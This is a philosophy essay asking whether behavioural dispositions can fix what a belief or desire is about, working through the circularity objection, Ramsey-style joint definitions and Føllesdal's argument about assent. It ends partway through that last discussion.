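# Behaviourism and intentionality: can dispositions to behave fix what a mental state is about?

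## Mental content, dispositions and three behaviourist claims

Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears are about things. A belief that the last train has left is about a train, and a wish for rain is about the weather. Philosophers use the term intentionality for this directedness of a mental state at something, whether or not that thing exists. A state's content is what it represents, and English usually gives it in a that-clause, as in "believes that the last train has left". States that relate a person to a content, such as belief and desire, are called propositional attitudes.

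Behaviourism is a family of views in psychology and philosophy that put outward behaviour in the place of inner experience. It flourished from about the 1920s until cognitive science displaced it in the 1960s. On a behaviourist account of intentionality, believing that the last train has left is only a readiness to do things like stop running for the platform, look for a taxi, or answer "gone" when somebody asks. Several quite different claims share the name "behaviourism", and whether this account could be right depends a good deal on which one is meant.

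### Directedness and the sentences that report it

The word "intentionality" goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* likens the mind to a bow whose arrows can have different targets. Beliefs, fears and regrets are directed states just as an intention to leave is, so intentionality has no special connection with doing something on purpose.

In 1595 Walter Raleigh sailed to the Orinoco to look for El Dorado, a city of gold that did not exist. He could not have entered El Dorado, because entering a city requires the city to exist, but he could still look for it. Nor was he looking for an idea of a city, since he already had that before he left England. The philosopher Franz Brentano, who brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, was still puzzling over this asymmetry in 1911. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,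 he suggested that year that thinking of something might be only "quasi-relational", since the thinker has to exist and the object does not. The case is awkward for a behaviourist because Raleigh's ships and his questions to the people he met stood in no physical relation to El Dorado. A behaviourist would have to explain what made this a search for El Dorado by the pattern of what Raleigh did and would have done.

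Directedness also depends on how a person thinks of the object. Suppose that Tom, a schoolboy, believes that Cicero denounced Catiline. He has also heard of Tully, but doesn't realise that this is an old English name for Cicero and thinks Tully was somebody else. Then "Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline" is true and "Tom believes that Tully denounced Catiline" is false. An intensional context (spelt with an s) is a position in a sentence where swapping two names for the same thing can change the sentence's truth value. Plain descriptions of movement do not create such contexts. If Tom's finger is pointing at a bust of Cicero, it is pointing at a bust of Tully, whatever Tom thinks. A behaviourist can reply that Tom's dispositions do reflect the difference, because he would nod at one question and shake his head at the other. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that the nod is assent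 and that the noise he nodded at was a question about Cicero.

Intentionality is a property of mental states and intensionality is a property of sentences, and the two do not correspond exactly. In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed using logical criteria to identify the sentences that report directed mental states. Suppes (1969), in *Behaviorism*, sets out Chisholm's criteria with examples. A sentence qualifies if neither it nor its denial implies that the thing it mentions exists ("Mr. Bailey hopes to find a three-headed calf"). It also qualifies if neither it nor its denial settles whether its that-clause is true, as with John's belief that there are polar bears in Africa, or if replacing a name with another name for the same thing can change the sentence's truth value.

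Some sentences pass the name-swapping test but have nothing to do with minds. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but it is not necessary that the number of planets is greater than seven. (Suppes's version uses nine, because Pluto then counted as a planet.) Other sentences seem to report directed states but fail the tests. If Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline, then Cicero did denounce him, so the sentence implies that its that-clause is true. Anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary also saw Émile Ajar, since Ajar was Gary's pen name, even if she would have sworn that she had never seen Ajar. Unless one insists that such bare seeing is not a directed state, an intensional context is useful evidence of intentionality but does not define it well.

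Brentano himself held that directedness distinguishes the mental from the physical: every mental phenomenon is directed at something, and no physical phenomenon is. Both claims are open to doubt. A pain or a spell of gloom does not obviously represent anything, and English sentences are about trains and weather although they are not mental. (The usual defence is that ink and sound derive their directedness from the people who use them.) But if no physical phenomenon is directed at anything, and bodily behaviour is physical, then no amount of behaviour can constitute a belief. A behaviourist about belief therefore has to show how directedness could arise from movements that lack it. Suppes, himself a behaviourist, described the task as giving truth conditions for belief sentences in nonintentional terms. He granted that two decades of literature had shown this to be hard, but was not pessimistic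 about its eventual success.

### Dispositions, from glass to belief

A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even while nothing is happening to it. Its fragility consists in the fact that it would shatter if someone dropped it on a stone floor, and would crack if someone struck it hard with a spoon. On this account, a disposition is a set of conditionals, each pairing a condition with a response, and the conditionals can be true of a glass that nobody ever drops. The "would" is essential because logicians also use a weaker "if", on which "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. On that reading, anything that nobody ever drops would count as fragile, even a cushion.

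Mental words can also be defined by dispositions. In *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932/33, reprinted in the anthology *Logical Positivism*), Rudolf Carnap proposed that "Person X is excited" means that X would react in a certain way if certain stimuli were now applied. He considered this form of definition provisional. Physicists once defined temperature by what a little mercury would do on contact with a body, and later defined it as the mean kinetic energy of molecules. Carnap expected psychologists to make a similar change once they knew the fine structure of the nervous system.

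In 1949 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that words such as "know" and "believe" stand for dispositions that show themselves in many ways. A fragile glass does more or less one thing, which is break, whereas a believer is prone to do "things of lots of different kinds" (Ryle, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*). Suppose Ruth believes that the footbridge near her house is unsafe. She walks the long way round, keeps her children off it, writes to the council, winces when a cyclist rides across, and answers "no" if a stranger asks whether it will hold. None of these is the belief, and she might hold the belief without ever doing any one of them.

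Ryle also thought that such a belief, like a motive, explains conduct in the way that brittleness explains why a glass broke. The stone's hitting the glass is a cause, meaning an event that brought the breaking about, whereas brittleness places the breaking in a pattern. Many philosophers have found this view hard to accept. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives the example of Brad, who behaves jealously at little provocation. People ordinarily suppose that Brad's jealousy causes this behaviour, but if his jealousy just is the tendency to behave that way, it cannot be the cause, because nothing causes itself. The objection is much more serious for Ryle than for Carnap, for whom "Mr. A is excited" refers to a physical structure in A's body. That structure can be a cause, and the disposition merely helps to identify it.

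The word "behaviour" is also unclear, because it can refer to bodily movements or to actions, which are described by what the agent meant to do. "Writes to the council" describes an action. D. W. Hamlyn complained in a 1953 passage, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no fixed series of movements makes up posting a letter, since people do it with either hand, on foot or from a car window. Ryle moved freely between describing movements and describing actions. Anyone who wants to explain mental words in non-mental ones cannot use descriptions of actions in this way, because "meant to" is itself a mental expression.

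### Kinds of behaviourism

Hardly anybody has held the crudest form of behaviourism, which denies that there are mental states. In *Mental States are like Diseases*, a study of W. V. Quine's behaviourism, Verhaegh observes that most of those who seem to deny mental states are saying that such states are not what people take them to be. His example is John B. Watson, the American psychologist who gave behaviourism its name and who wrote in 1913 that "thought processes are really motor habits in the larynx". Watson was offering a theory of what thinking is, which would be odd if he believed that nobody thinks.

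Watson's more lasting proposal concerned method. Experimenters who relied on trained introspection kept failing to reproduce one another's results, so he wanted psychologists to study which stimuli lead to which responses instead. B. F. Skinner later ruled out hypotheses about inner physiological processes as well as appeals to inward experience. He argued that when someone says a man stole a loaf because he was hungry, the psychologist still has to find the external conditions that made him hungry, and those conditions would have been enough to explain the theft. Skinner accepted that the man was hungry but thought that mentioning it added nothing to the explanation. A psychologist could follow this advice strictly and hold any view about what makes a belief a belief about bread, so behaviourism as a method has little bearing on content.

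Carnap's behaviourism was a thesis about language. He held that every sentence of psychology can be translated into the language of physics, and argued for this by comparing two sentences, "This wooden support is very firm" and "Mr. A is now excited". An observer infers the firmness from colour and shape, and the excitement from facial expression or even handwriting, relying in each case on a generalisation about what usually goes together. On Carnap's account, the first sentence means that the support has a structure such that it would not visibly give under a slight load and would bend without breaking under a heavier one. The second means that Mr. A has a bodily structure marked by a high pulse, fast breathing, and a disposition to give vehement, unsatisfactory answers and to move about in agitation. No physicist would add that the support also contains a hidden force of firmness. Most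 psychologists wanted to add a hidden excitement behind A's bodily state, and Carnap thought that this was the same mistake. He maintained that a sentence has no content beyond what someone could test, and that nobody could test for the hidden force or the hidden excitement.

A natural objection is that we could simply ask Mr. A. Carnap answered that we have to understand A's testimony before we can treat it as true or false, and that we understand it only if we could test it. So if the claim that there is something extra was meaningless before A spoke, it is still meaningless when A makes it.

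Carl Hempel, a philosopher from the same movement, gave the translation thesis its best-known example in 1935. In the version that Verhaegh quotes, "Paul has a toothache" translates into a list of test sentences: Paul weeps and makes certain gestures; when asked "What is the matter?", he says "I have a toothache"; closer examination reveals a decayed tooth with exposed pulp. Hempel held that the mental word abbreviates this list, and that whether toothaches really exist in addition is a pseudo-question.

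These examples help less with belief than they appear to. A decayed tooth and a high pulse are physical facts but hardly behaviour, so the translations already go beyond behaviour. Neither toothache nor excitement has a content that a that-clause could give. The translations also rely on content without acknowledging it. An "unsatisfactory answer" is unsatisfactory because of what it means, and calling something an "answer" already treats it as more than a noise. Carnap conceded that many of his terms had not yet been reduced to physics, and he regarded this as work still to be done.

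In 1947 Hempel added a footnote to his paper calling the thesis too restrictive. He now held that scientists can attach test conditions to every hypothesis, but that these need not exhaust its meaning. Quine rejected translation for a more general reason. He argued that we test statements against evidence in groups, so no single statement has its own list of tests into which it could be translated. If he is right, the principle Carnap relied on fails for statements about wood as well as statements about minds.

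Quine is on most lists of behaviourists, although he argued that behaviour leaves translation between languages indeterminate. The behaviourism he kept was a view about evidence. A child learns the word "anxious" from adults who can see only her face and her situation. After a few such lessons she notices that the occasions feel similar, and she begins to call herself anxious even when she shows none of the outward signs from which she learned the word. Verhaegh shows that Quine was willing to tolerate mental terms as physicists tolerate "electron", as hidden variables justified by their role in a larger theory, provided that they do not stray too far from behaviour for too long.

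Cheng (2018), in *Quine's Naturalism and Behaviorisms*, uses an example from Gilbert Harman to show how little behaviourism about evidence claims. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton has gone by. The trail is her only evidence, but her conclusion is about the proton, which is not made of vapour. Cheng is writing about theories of meaning, and concludes that behaviourism about evidence is compatible with the mentalism that Quine opposed. Dagfinn Føllesdal, who argued against behaviourist accounts of intentional states, also read Quine as a behaviourist about evidence only.

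### The definition, determination and evidence claims

For the question whether behaviour fixes what a mental state is about, three claims matter.

- The definition claim: statements about belief and desire can be translated into statements about behaviour in non-mental words.
- The determination claim: two systems alike in all their behavioural dispositions must be alike in content.
- The evidence claim: observable behaviour is the only evidence we have about another's mind.

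The definition claim is Carnap and Hempel's thesis, narrowed from physical facts in general to behaviour. The determination claim is the part of Ryle's view that one can still hold after giving up on spelling out the dispositions. The evidence claim is a strict form of Quine's view. The definition claim entails the determination claim. If "Ruth believes that the footbridge is unsafe" means the same as some statement about how Ruth would behave, then the same is true of anyone who shares all her dispositions, so that person has the belief too.

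The evidence claim entails neither of the other two. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Ingrid thinks that a belief is a sentence stored in the brain. Ingrid has never looked inside Ruth's head, and works out what Ruth believes from her detours and warnings, which she takes to be the only evidence there is. Ingrid can consistently add that another brain might produce exactly the same detours and warnings, actual and possible, from a different stored sentence. She would then be denying the determination claim, and therefore also the definition claim, which entails it.

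Ingrid may be wrong about brains. Another drawback of her view is that nobody could ever discover from behaviour that Ruth and the owner of that other brain believed different things, and some will take that as a reason to think the two believe the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* calls the step from "behaviour warrants the attribution of belief" to "believing consists in behaviour" short and in some ways appealing. The step is short only for someone who already agrees with Carnap that there is no difference where no test could find one. That is a principle about meaning, which the evidence claim does not include.

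One can also hold the determination claim without the definition claim. The black dots in a newspaper photograph settle whether it looks like a face, and two prints with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in that respect. But viewers have no definition of "looks like a face" in terms of the positions of dots, and there may be none short enough to state. Ruth's friend Omar could likewise think that anybody who would do and say just what Ruth would, in every possible circumstance, believes what she believes, even though no sentence about movements and noises translates "believes that the footbridge is unsafe". One of Carnap's own arguments supports this kind of position better than it supports his. He answered the objection that physics cannot capture the difference between beckoning and merely moving an arm by pointing out that viewers would understand two physically identical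 films in the same way. This shows that viewers' understanding does not vary without some physical variation, but it does not provide a physical description of beckoning, which Carnap admitted was still missing.

Omar need not accept the evidence claim either. A materials scientist can tell from a crystal's structure that it is brittle without striking it, and a sufficiently good brain scan might tell Omar what Ruth would do at the footbridge before she gets there. The scan would then be evidence about her belief, even though on his view the belief depends only on her dispositions.

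A defender of the definition claim has one more reply to Omar. If dispositions settle content, one could in principle list every complete pattern of dispositions that goes with believing that the footbridge is unsafe, and join them all with "or". The result would be true of exactly the people who have the belief. But the list would be endless, since there is no limit to the circumstances Ruth might face or to the other things she might believe and want. And whoever compiled it could decide which patterns belong on it only by asking, for each one, whether a person with those dispositions would believe that the footbridge is unsafe.

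## Why a single belief cannot be defined by behaviour alone

The natural way to define a belief by behaviour is to start with one belief and something that people who hold it typically do. People who think it is going to rain take umbrellas, so one might propose that "Ruth believes that it will rain" means that Ruth is disposed to take an umbrella when she goes out. A strict behaviourist would still have to describe this action as movements, but the proposal fails even if we allow the definition to mention actions. Most philosophers think that more careful proposals fail in the same way, because of the circularity objection, which goes back to two books from 1957, Chisholm's *Perceiving* and the British logician Peter Geach's *Mental Acts*.

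### The umbrella

Ruth might believe that it will rain but leave the umbrella at home because she likes walking in the rain. The definition therefore needs a condition about what she wants: Ruth believes that it will rain if and only if she is disposed to take an umbrella provided that she wants to stay dry.

"Wants" is a mental word, so the definition claim requires a definition of it too. Wanting to stay dry can't be defined as being disposed to take an umbrella when rain is on the way. However much Ruth hates getting wet, she will leave her umbrella behind if she thinks the day will be fine, even when rain is on the way. She is disposed to take it when she *believes* that it will rain, and "believes that it will rain" is the expression we set out to define.

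Defining the desire to stay dry by other behaviour, such as a disposition to run for cover once it starts raining, gives the same result. Ruth will run to the bandstand only if she has noticed it and thinks its roof is sound. The original definition left out further beliefs too, since she has to think that umbrellas keep rain off and that the thing in the stand is an umbrella. Other desires can also interfere. She may want to stay dry but want even more not to look fussy in front of a colleague.

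A more promising idea is to define the desire first, without mentioning any belief. The psychologist Edward Tolman and the philosopher Stephen Pepper tried something like this for purposes, and *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980) examines their proposal. They held that an agent acts with a certain purpose if and only if it persists until it reaches the goal and is "docile" with respect to it. An agent persists if it keeps varying its responses until one of them is followed by the goal, and it is docile if, roughly, it learns from what worked. This definition fits a rat in a maze quite well, but it fits people less well, because a person stops trying when she thinks she has succeeded, whether or not she has, and doesn't start if she thinks the goal is impossible. For example, a man who longs to make peace with his brother won't try to if he wrongly believes that his brother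 is dead.

The difficulty also appears if we start from the act and work back to the states behind it. Ruth takes the umbrella from the stand on her way out. Each of these pairs would explain what she did:

| What Ruth believes | What Ruth wants |
|---|---|
| It will rain. | To stay dry |
| It will be hot and cloudless. | To have some shade |
| The umbrella belongs to Omar, whom she is meeting for lunch. | To give it back |

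Watching her for longer would help. If she opens the umbrella in bright sunshine, the second row looks likely, unless she wants to check it for holes. If we ask her, her answer shows what she believes only if she wants to tell the truth. In practice we narrow down the pairs by assuming that people's beliefs, desires and actions fit together sensibly, and decision theorists have proved results about when a person's choices fit only one pair. That assumption concerns beliefs and desires together, so we cannot use it to define one belief in isolation.

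### Geach's gardener and Chisholm's aunt

Geach made the point against Gilbert Ryle, who had described a gardener expecting rain. The gardener leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Geach objected, as Place reports in a study of Ryle's behaviourism, that this counts as rain-expecting behaviour only because we assume that a gardener wants the garden to do well. A disgruntled servant who expected rain but hoped to ruin the garden would act differently. Geach's better example is Samuel Johnson, who did penance by standing in the marketplace at Uttoxeter. Geach suggested that Johnson may have begun his penance by standing there bareheaded until the threatened shower came. An onlooker who didn't know about the penance would see a bareheaded man under dark clouds and conclude that he did not expect rain.

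Geach showed that a belief leads to definite behaviour only given some desire. Place notes that this is only half of the circle. Other writers added that a desire leads to definite behaviour only given beliefs about how to satisfy it.

Chisholm tried to make the behaviourist's definition work and kept repairing it. He thought expecting was the directed state with the best chance of a behavioural definition, since events meet or upset our expectations in fairly visible ways. On the definition he tried, to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfil, or that its failure to happen would disrupt. He was willing to suppose that psychologists could explain "fulfil" by reinforcement and "disrupt" by shock or surprise.

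Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If the definition is right, meeting her there would fulfil his bodily state, or not meeting her would disrupt it. But Jones may meet his aunt, take her for somebody else, and be disappointed although she came. He may also take a stranger for his aunt and be satisfied. So the definition has to require that Jones perceives his aunt. "Perceives" must refer to a directed state here, since light from his aunt reached his eyes even when he mistook her for somebody else. If Jones is at the railway station but believes he is at the bus terminal, running into his aunt may astonish him, so the definition also needs a condition about where he believes he is.

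Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, had already given other versions of this case. In one, Jones hears that his aunt is waiting at the station but stays away. In another, he goes there briefly, without caring much whether he sees her, and feels neither surprise nor satisfaction. Adding that he has to look for her wouldn't help, because "look for" also describes a directed state, as Raleigh's search showed, and something might interrupt his search anyway.

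Some philosophers hoped that speech would solve this problem, because Ruth can simply say that it will rain. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer suggested that believing in unicorns is partly a disposition to utter sentences containing words that refer to unicorns. Chisholm replied that "refers to" needs explaining as much as "believes" does. The German word *Einhorn* refers to unicorns only because German speakers use it to refer to them, and the sound has no meaning apart from what they think and intend.

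Rudolf Carnap tried to define what a word means to a speaker by behaviour alone. He took the meaning to be the general condition an object must satisfy for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose that Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, takes it for a dog, and says yes when someone asks "*Hund?*". Then the fox satisfies the condition, so Karl's word for dogs covers foxes. Counting only the things to which Karl usually applies the word would not solve the problem. If this is the only fox he has ever met, it fails the condition for his word *Fuchs*, which he did not apply to it. The obvious repair is to define the meaning as the condition Karl must *believe* an object satisfies before he will apply the word to it. Carnap later conceded that "designates" should be defined in terms of "believes", so defining "believes" in terms of "designates" would be circular.

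Chisholm did not claim to have proved that every such definition must fail. His 1952 paper concluded only that the presumption lay with Franz Brentano, who held that nothing physical is directed at anything. "Sentences about Believing", a paper of 1955–56, discussed several more definitions. Chisholm also allowed for exceptions. When a dog hears a bell and expects food, it may be in a bodily state that leads to a shock if no food comes, and physiologists may one day be able to describe this state without mentioning food or expectation. Infants' expectations may be equally simple. If adult beliefs could be shown to be built up out of states like the dog's, they could be defined without circularity, but nobody had shown this when Chisholm wrote. However, he had tried to define one state at a time, and his failures are what we would expect if beliefs and desires affect behaviour only in combination,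 whether or not they are physical.

### The argument and the claim it refutes

Put step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. A behavioural definition of a belief states, in non-mental words, what anyone with that belief would do under specified conditions.
2. What a person with a given belief would do depends on what she wants and on what else she believes.
3. So a correct definition of the belief has to mention desires and other beliefs.
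4. What a person with a given desire would do depends on what she believes.
5. So a correct definition of the desire has to mention beliefs.
6. Therefore, if we replace mental words with their definitions one at a time, we never reach a statement that contains no mental words.

This is a strong argument against the definition claim if that claim is about one belief at a time. Carl Hempel gave his toothache sentence its own list of tests, and the argument shows why no such list can define "Ruth believes that it will rain".

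The six steps don't count against the determination claim, because they don't imply that someone with all of Ruth's dispositions could have different beliefs. According to step 2, a belief doesn't determine behaviour without the accompanying desires, but all of a person's dispositions taken together could still determine all her beliefs and desires. The six steps don't count against the evidence claim either, since behaviour can be our only evidence for both beliefs and desires.

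Place uses Ohm's law to make a similar reply on Ryle's behalf. The current through a wire depends on the voltage across it and on the wire's resistance. An engineer who knows only one of these cannot predict the current, but nobody concludes that resistance is something over and above how the wire behaves under voltage. Belief and desire might be dispositions that combine in this way. The comparison is a good defence of Ryle's view that beliefs are dispositions. It gives less support to Hempel's translations, because physicists can measure voltage without first knowing the wire's resistance, whereas it is hard to measure what Ruth wants without assuming something about what she believes.

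A behaviourist might instead question the step from 2 to 3. Philosophers who work on dispositions now mostly accept that a thing can have a disposition and still not behave as we would expect. If a sorcerer stood guard over a fragile glass, ready to coat it with something protective the instant anyone struck it, the glass would still be fragile although it would not break. Perhaps Ruth is likewise disposed to take an umbrella whenever she believes that it will rain, and her love of getting wet prevents the disposition from showing. The definition could then leave out her desires.

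Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, considers this move, using assertion rather than umbrellas as the example, and rejects it. He grants that it deals with the counterexamples. But the sorcerer is incidental to the glass's fragility. Someone could understand fragility without having heard of sorcerers, but could not understand what a belief is without knowing that what people do about rain depends on what they want. A definition of belief that omits this dependence therefore omits part of what it was supposed to define. This seems right, and it suggests that the definition should explicitly include the connections between states, in some harmless way.

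### Defining all the states at once

Steps 3 and 5 rely on the assumption that a definition can mention other beliefs and desires only by using mental words for them. In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to avoid this restriction for scientific theories. According to Schlosser, David Lewis was the first to use Ramsey's method to define mental states by their causal roles without circularity, in 1972.

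Suppose that we have a very small theory about Ruth and people like her. Dark clouds tend to cause the belief that it will rain. A recent soaking tends to cause the desire to stay dry. The belief and the desire together tend to cause the arm movements by which people take umbrellas, and neither does so without the other. We can write the whole theory as

$$T(\text{belief}, \text{desire}; \text{stimuli}, \text{movements})$$

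The theory has two mental terms. Ramsey's method is to replace each of them with a variable and to say that something fits:

$$\exists x\, \exists y\; T(x, y; \text{stimuli}, \text{movements})$$

In words, there are states $x$ and $y$ such that dark clouds tend to cause $x$, a soaking tends to cause $y$, and the two together, but neither separately, tend to cause the arm movements. The sentence contains no mental words, and it yields a definition of each state:

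- Ruth believes that it will rain if and only if there are states $x$ and $y$ such that $T(x, y; \text{stimuli}, \text{movements})$ and Ruth is in $x$.
- Ruth wants to stay dry if and only if there are states $x$ and $y$ such that $T(x, y; \text{stimuli}, \text{movements})$ and Ruth is in $y$.

The belief and the desire still depend on each other, but this does not make the definitions circular. Similarly, neither of the equations $x + y = 10$ and $x - y = 4$ gives the value of $x$ or $y$ on its own, but together they give $x = 7$ and $y = 3$. The umbrella definitions were circular because each one used a word that the other was supposed to explain. The definitions above use neither word. They express the dependence between the two states as a relation between $x$ and $y$, and explain both states by the complete pattern.

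The theory must include the stimuli, the clouds and the soaking, to distinguish $x$ from $y$. If it said only that the two states together cause the arm movements, $x$ and $y$ would be interchangeable, and someone who wanted to stay dry but expected sunshine would count as believing that it will rain.

The little theory is false, since people also take umbrellas for shade, and people who are dreading rain sometimes forget them. A true theory would have to include all the other states that came up in the cases of Ruth and Jones. It could not list them one by one, because there is no limit to what people can believe. It would need general principles, for example that anyone who wants something and thinks a certain act will bring it about tends to perform that act. It would also need a rule matching inner states to contents. Nobody has written out such a theory. Still, the joint method shows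 that belief's dependence on desire does not in principle prevent a definition in non-mental words, and that is enough to answer the circularity objection.

### Behaviourism or functionalism

The joint definitions above avoid mental words, as the definition claim requires, but a behaviourist who adopts them no longer defines mental states by behaviour alone. "There are states $x$ and $y$" describes what happens in Ruth between the clouds and the arm movements. This makes the definitions functionalist. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever inner state has a certain causal role, meaning a certain place in a network of causes that includes stimuli, behaviour and other inner states.

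Suppose that in some other creature clouds and soakings both act on one undivided state, and that this state makes it take an umbrella in exactly the circumstances in which Ruth would. The creature has the same umbrella-taking dispositions as Ruth, but it has no pair of states that fits the theory, so according to the joint definition it does not believe that it will rain. A functionalist can accept this result, but a behaviourist cannot, because behaviourism holds that believing consists only in having the dispositions.

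Behaviourists have looked for ways to keep the benefits of joint definition without this drawback. Robert Francescotti's Syracuse University dissertation, *Behavior and Mental Content* (1991), defends behaviourism as an account of our ordinary concepts of belief, desire and thought. Francescotti agrees with Ryle that one cannot define these states in isolation, because how we show our beliefs depends on our desires and vice versa. Unlike many of Ryle's admirers, he also claims that we can use behavioural facts alone, stated in a non-mental vocabulary, to specify what makes a state a belief and what gives it its content. He argues that his account compares well with popular forms of functionalism.

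This is the definition claim again, applied to all the states together. The circularity objection does not refute it, but it does raise the question of how a behaviourist can tell the belief from the desire. In the little theory, each was a separate cause. Without inner causes, the behaviourist has only Ruth's tendency to take umbrellas after clouds and soakings. A behaviourist could say that the belief is the way her dispositions change with the clouds, and the desire is the way they change with the soakings. Belief and desire would then be two patterns in her dispositions, not two things inside her. This is at least coherent, but it is much less clear whether it could work for beliefs about El Dorado, since nothing in the surroundings varies with El Dorado. Francescotti describes his theory as completely, or at least predominantly, behaviouristic. The qualification is important because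 a single condition about inner causes would make the theory functionalist.

Other sympathisers have given up trying to define mental states in terms of behaviour. Alksnis and Reynolds, in *Revaluing the behaviorist ghost in enactivism and embodied cognition*, take from Ryle a "holistic" behaviourism, on which talk of mental states is talk about habits and tendencies in a social setting. They use Ryle's example of the habitual smoker, who is prone to smoke except when he is eating, sleeping, lecturing or at a funeral. Because they make no commitment to reducing mental terms to anything else, the circularity objection does not apply to them, but this leaves Brentano's challenge to behaviourists unanswered.

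The boldest claim for joint definition comes from Markus Schlosser, a philosopher at University College Dublin, who argues that behaviourists can use exactly the same Ramsey sentences as functionalists. A disposition usually has a causal basis, a property that produces the response to the stimulus, such as the molecular structure of a fragile glass. Behaviourists can accept that people's dispositions have causal bases too, and can let $x$ and $y$ stand for them. These bases can also interfere with one another, as when a tired man lies awake because he has drunk too much coffee. According to Schlosser, earlier writers overlooked this solution because they thought of dispositions only as conditionals about the whole person, which don't allow for interactions between parts.

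Schlosser denies that this turns behaviourism into functionalism. In his view, functionalists believe in inner representations, states inside a person that carry content, while behaviourists ascribe content only to the person as a whole. This is a real disagreement, but it probably isn't what separates the two theories. Schlosser introduces functionalism as the view that we can analyse mental states by their causal roles, and his behaviourist analyses them that way too. The creature with one undivided state has all of Ruth's relevant dispositions, yet it fails Schlosser's definition as well as the functionalist's. A theory with this consequence is inconsistent with the determination claim, even if we call it behaviourism.

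### Plans and silent speech

Schlosser defends behaviourism against the circularity objection but rejects it on two other grounds, one of which concerns the contents of desires and intentions. We mostly want outcomes, and we act in whatever way we think will bring them about. Someone may intend to move to another town before she has any idea how to do it. According to Schlosser, there is no behavioural disposition to move to another town, because no particular kind of behaviour corresponds to that content. Defining the intention jointly with her beliefs about means does not help, because she has no such beliefs yet.

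Ryle would probably have answered that a disposition need not involve a plan. If a colleague mentioned a vacancy in Leeds, the woman would ask about it, and if her landlord offered her a new three-year lease, she would hesitate. Both conditionals can be true of her today, although neither event has crossed her mind. So her dispositions may well differ from those of someone who intends to stay. But the behaviourist still cannot say why asking about Leeds and hesitating over a lease belong together, except that someone who intended to move would do both. Schlosser's objection therefore damages the definition claim much more than the determination claim.

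Schlosser also appeals to inner speech, the experience of words running through one's head when one is saying nothing aloud, and to mental imagery. Both plainly occur. A traditional behaviourist recognises only dispositions and the behaviour that manifests them. Silently saying "it's going to rain" is not a disposition, because it happens at a particular moment, and it is not outward behaviour either. Some recent opponents of inner representation describe imagery as the re-enactment of perception, and one could similarly describe inner speech as re-enacted talking. Schlosser asks what it is re-enacted *as*, if not as outward behaviour or as an inner representation, and finds no answer.

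John B. Watson could have pointed to the larynx, but few people now believe his theory of thought. A behaviourist could also treat inner speech as Place treated attention. In 1954 Place argued against Ryle that paying attention is an inner activity. He later argued that such activities are brain processes, but he kept the dispositional account for belief, knowledge and motives. Taking this approach to inner speech gives up behaviourism as a theory of the whole mind, and Schlosser is right that a theory of the whole mind has to include daydreams. Ruth's belief that it will rain differs from inner speech because she still holds it while she is thinking about lunch and no words about the weather are running through her head.

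## Føllesdal's argument against behaviourist accounts of intentional states

The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal argued that behaviourists already rely on concepts such as belief and perception when they pick out the behaviour that serves as their evidence. Proponents of the circularity objection, by contrast, take this behaviour for granted and question whether anyone can define a belief in terms of it.

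Føllesdal completed his doctoral thesis at Harvard under W. V. Quine in 1961. He was also a leading interpreter of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which studies how things appear in experience. He agreed with Quine that all our evidence about other people is public, and with Husserl that a theory of human beings has to cover how the world looks from each person's point of view.

Føllesdal contributed *Intentionality and Behaviorism* to a congress in Hannover in August 1979, and it appeared in the proceedings in 1982. He used "intentionality" in Brentano and Husserl's sense. According to the publisher's summary, behaviourist positions are so varied and vague that even their proponents disagree on the definitions. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Dagfinn Føllesdal*, he said that disputes about labels in general made him want to ask what exactly the critic was criticising.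 The summary also gives his positive thesis that the study of human beings needs several connected theories. He criticised Quine more specifically in lectures at Uppsala in February 1987, which Lindström and Rabinowicz (1987) summarised in *Føllesdal i Uppsala* for a Swedish philosophy journal.

Combined, the paper and the lectures yield an argument about intentional concepts, meaning concepts of directed states such as belief, desire or seeing something as a hare:

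- Quine's evidence about a language consists of cases in which speakers assent to sentences or dissent from them, and nobody can say which reactions are assent and dissent without using intentional concepts.
- What people say depends on how they perceive their surroundings, and two people can perceive different things although their senses receive the same stimuli.
- Actions are different from bodily movements, and a theory of what people say and do has to be about their actions.
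- A theory of human beings therefore has to include theories of perception and action, which use intentional concepts, and has to connect them with theories of meaning, reference and knowledge.

### Quine's evidence

Quine wanted to explain how people learn and translate languages without assuming anything about what they believe or mean, so he allowed only one form of evidence. As Lindström and Rabinowicz explain, a linguist observes the conditions under which a speaker assents to or dissents from a string of sounds. Quine called these conditions the sentence's stimulus meaning. The method suits sentences like "It's snowing", to which people assent on some occasions and not on others. If a sentence has the same stimulus meaning for all speakers of the language, it is an observation sentence, and the linguist can match it with a sentence of her own language that has the same stimulus meaning.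 To translate anything else, she needs hypotheses about grammar and vocabulary that go beyond the evidence.

The stimuli are events at the speaker's sense organs, and she doesn't observe or refer to them. Someone who says "It's snowing" is talking about the snow, and probably knows nothing about the pattern of light on her retinas.

Quine agreed with Chisholm that nobody could define words like "believes" in non-mental terms, and in *Word and Object* (1960) he concluded that strict science should do without them. Chisholm's argument was therefore little threat to him. But Quine could not do without assent, because his theory of language would have had no evidence without it. If Føllesdal was right about assent, Quine's theory relied on intentional concepts from the start.

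### Assent and dissent

Lindström and Rabinowicz report Føllesdal's claim about assent without his reasons, but it is easy to think of some. People assent by saying "yes", nodding, ticking a box, or grunting, and these acts have no shape or sound in common. Many nods are not assent. People also nod in time to music, because they are falling asleep, or to hurry a speaker along. Roughly, a nod is assent if the person thinks that somebody has put a sentence to her and nods to show that she accepts it as true. This description mentions several directed states, including her thought that somebody has put a sentence to her and her acceptance of that sentence as true.

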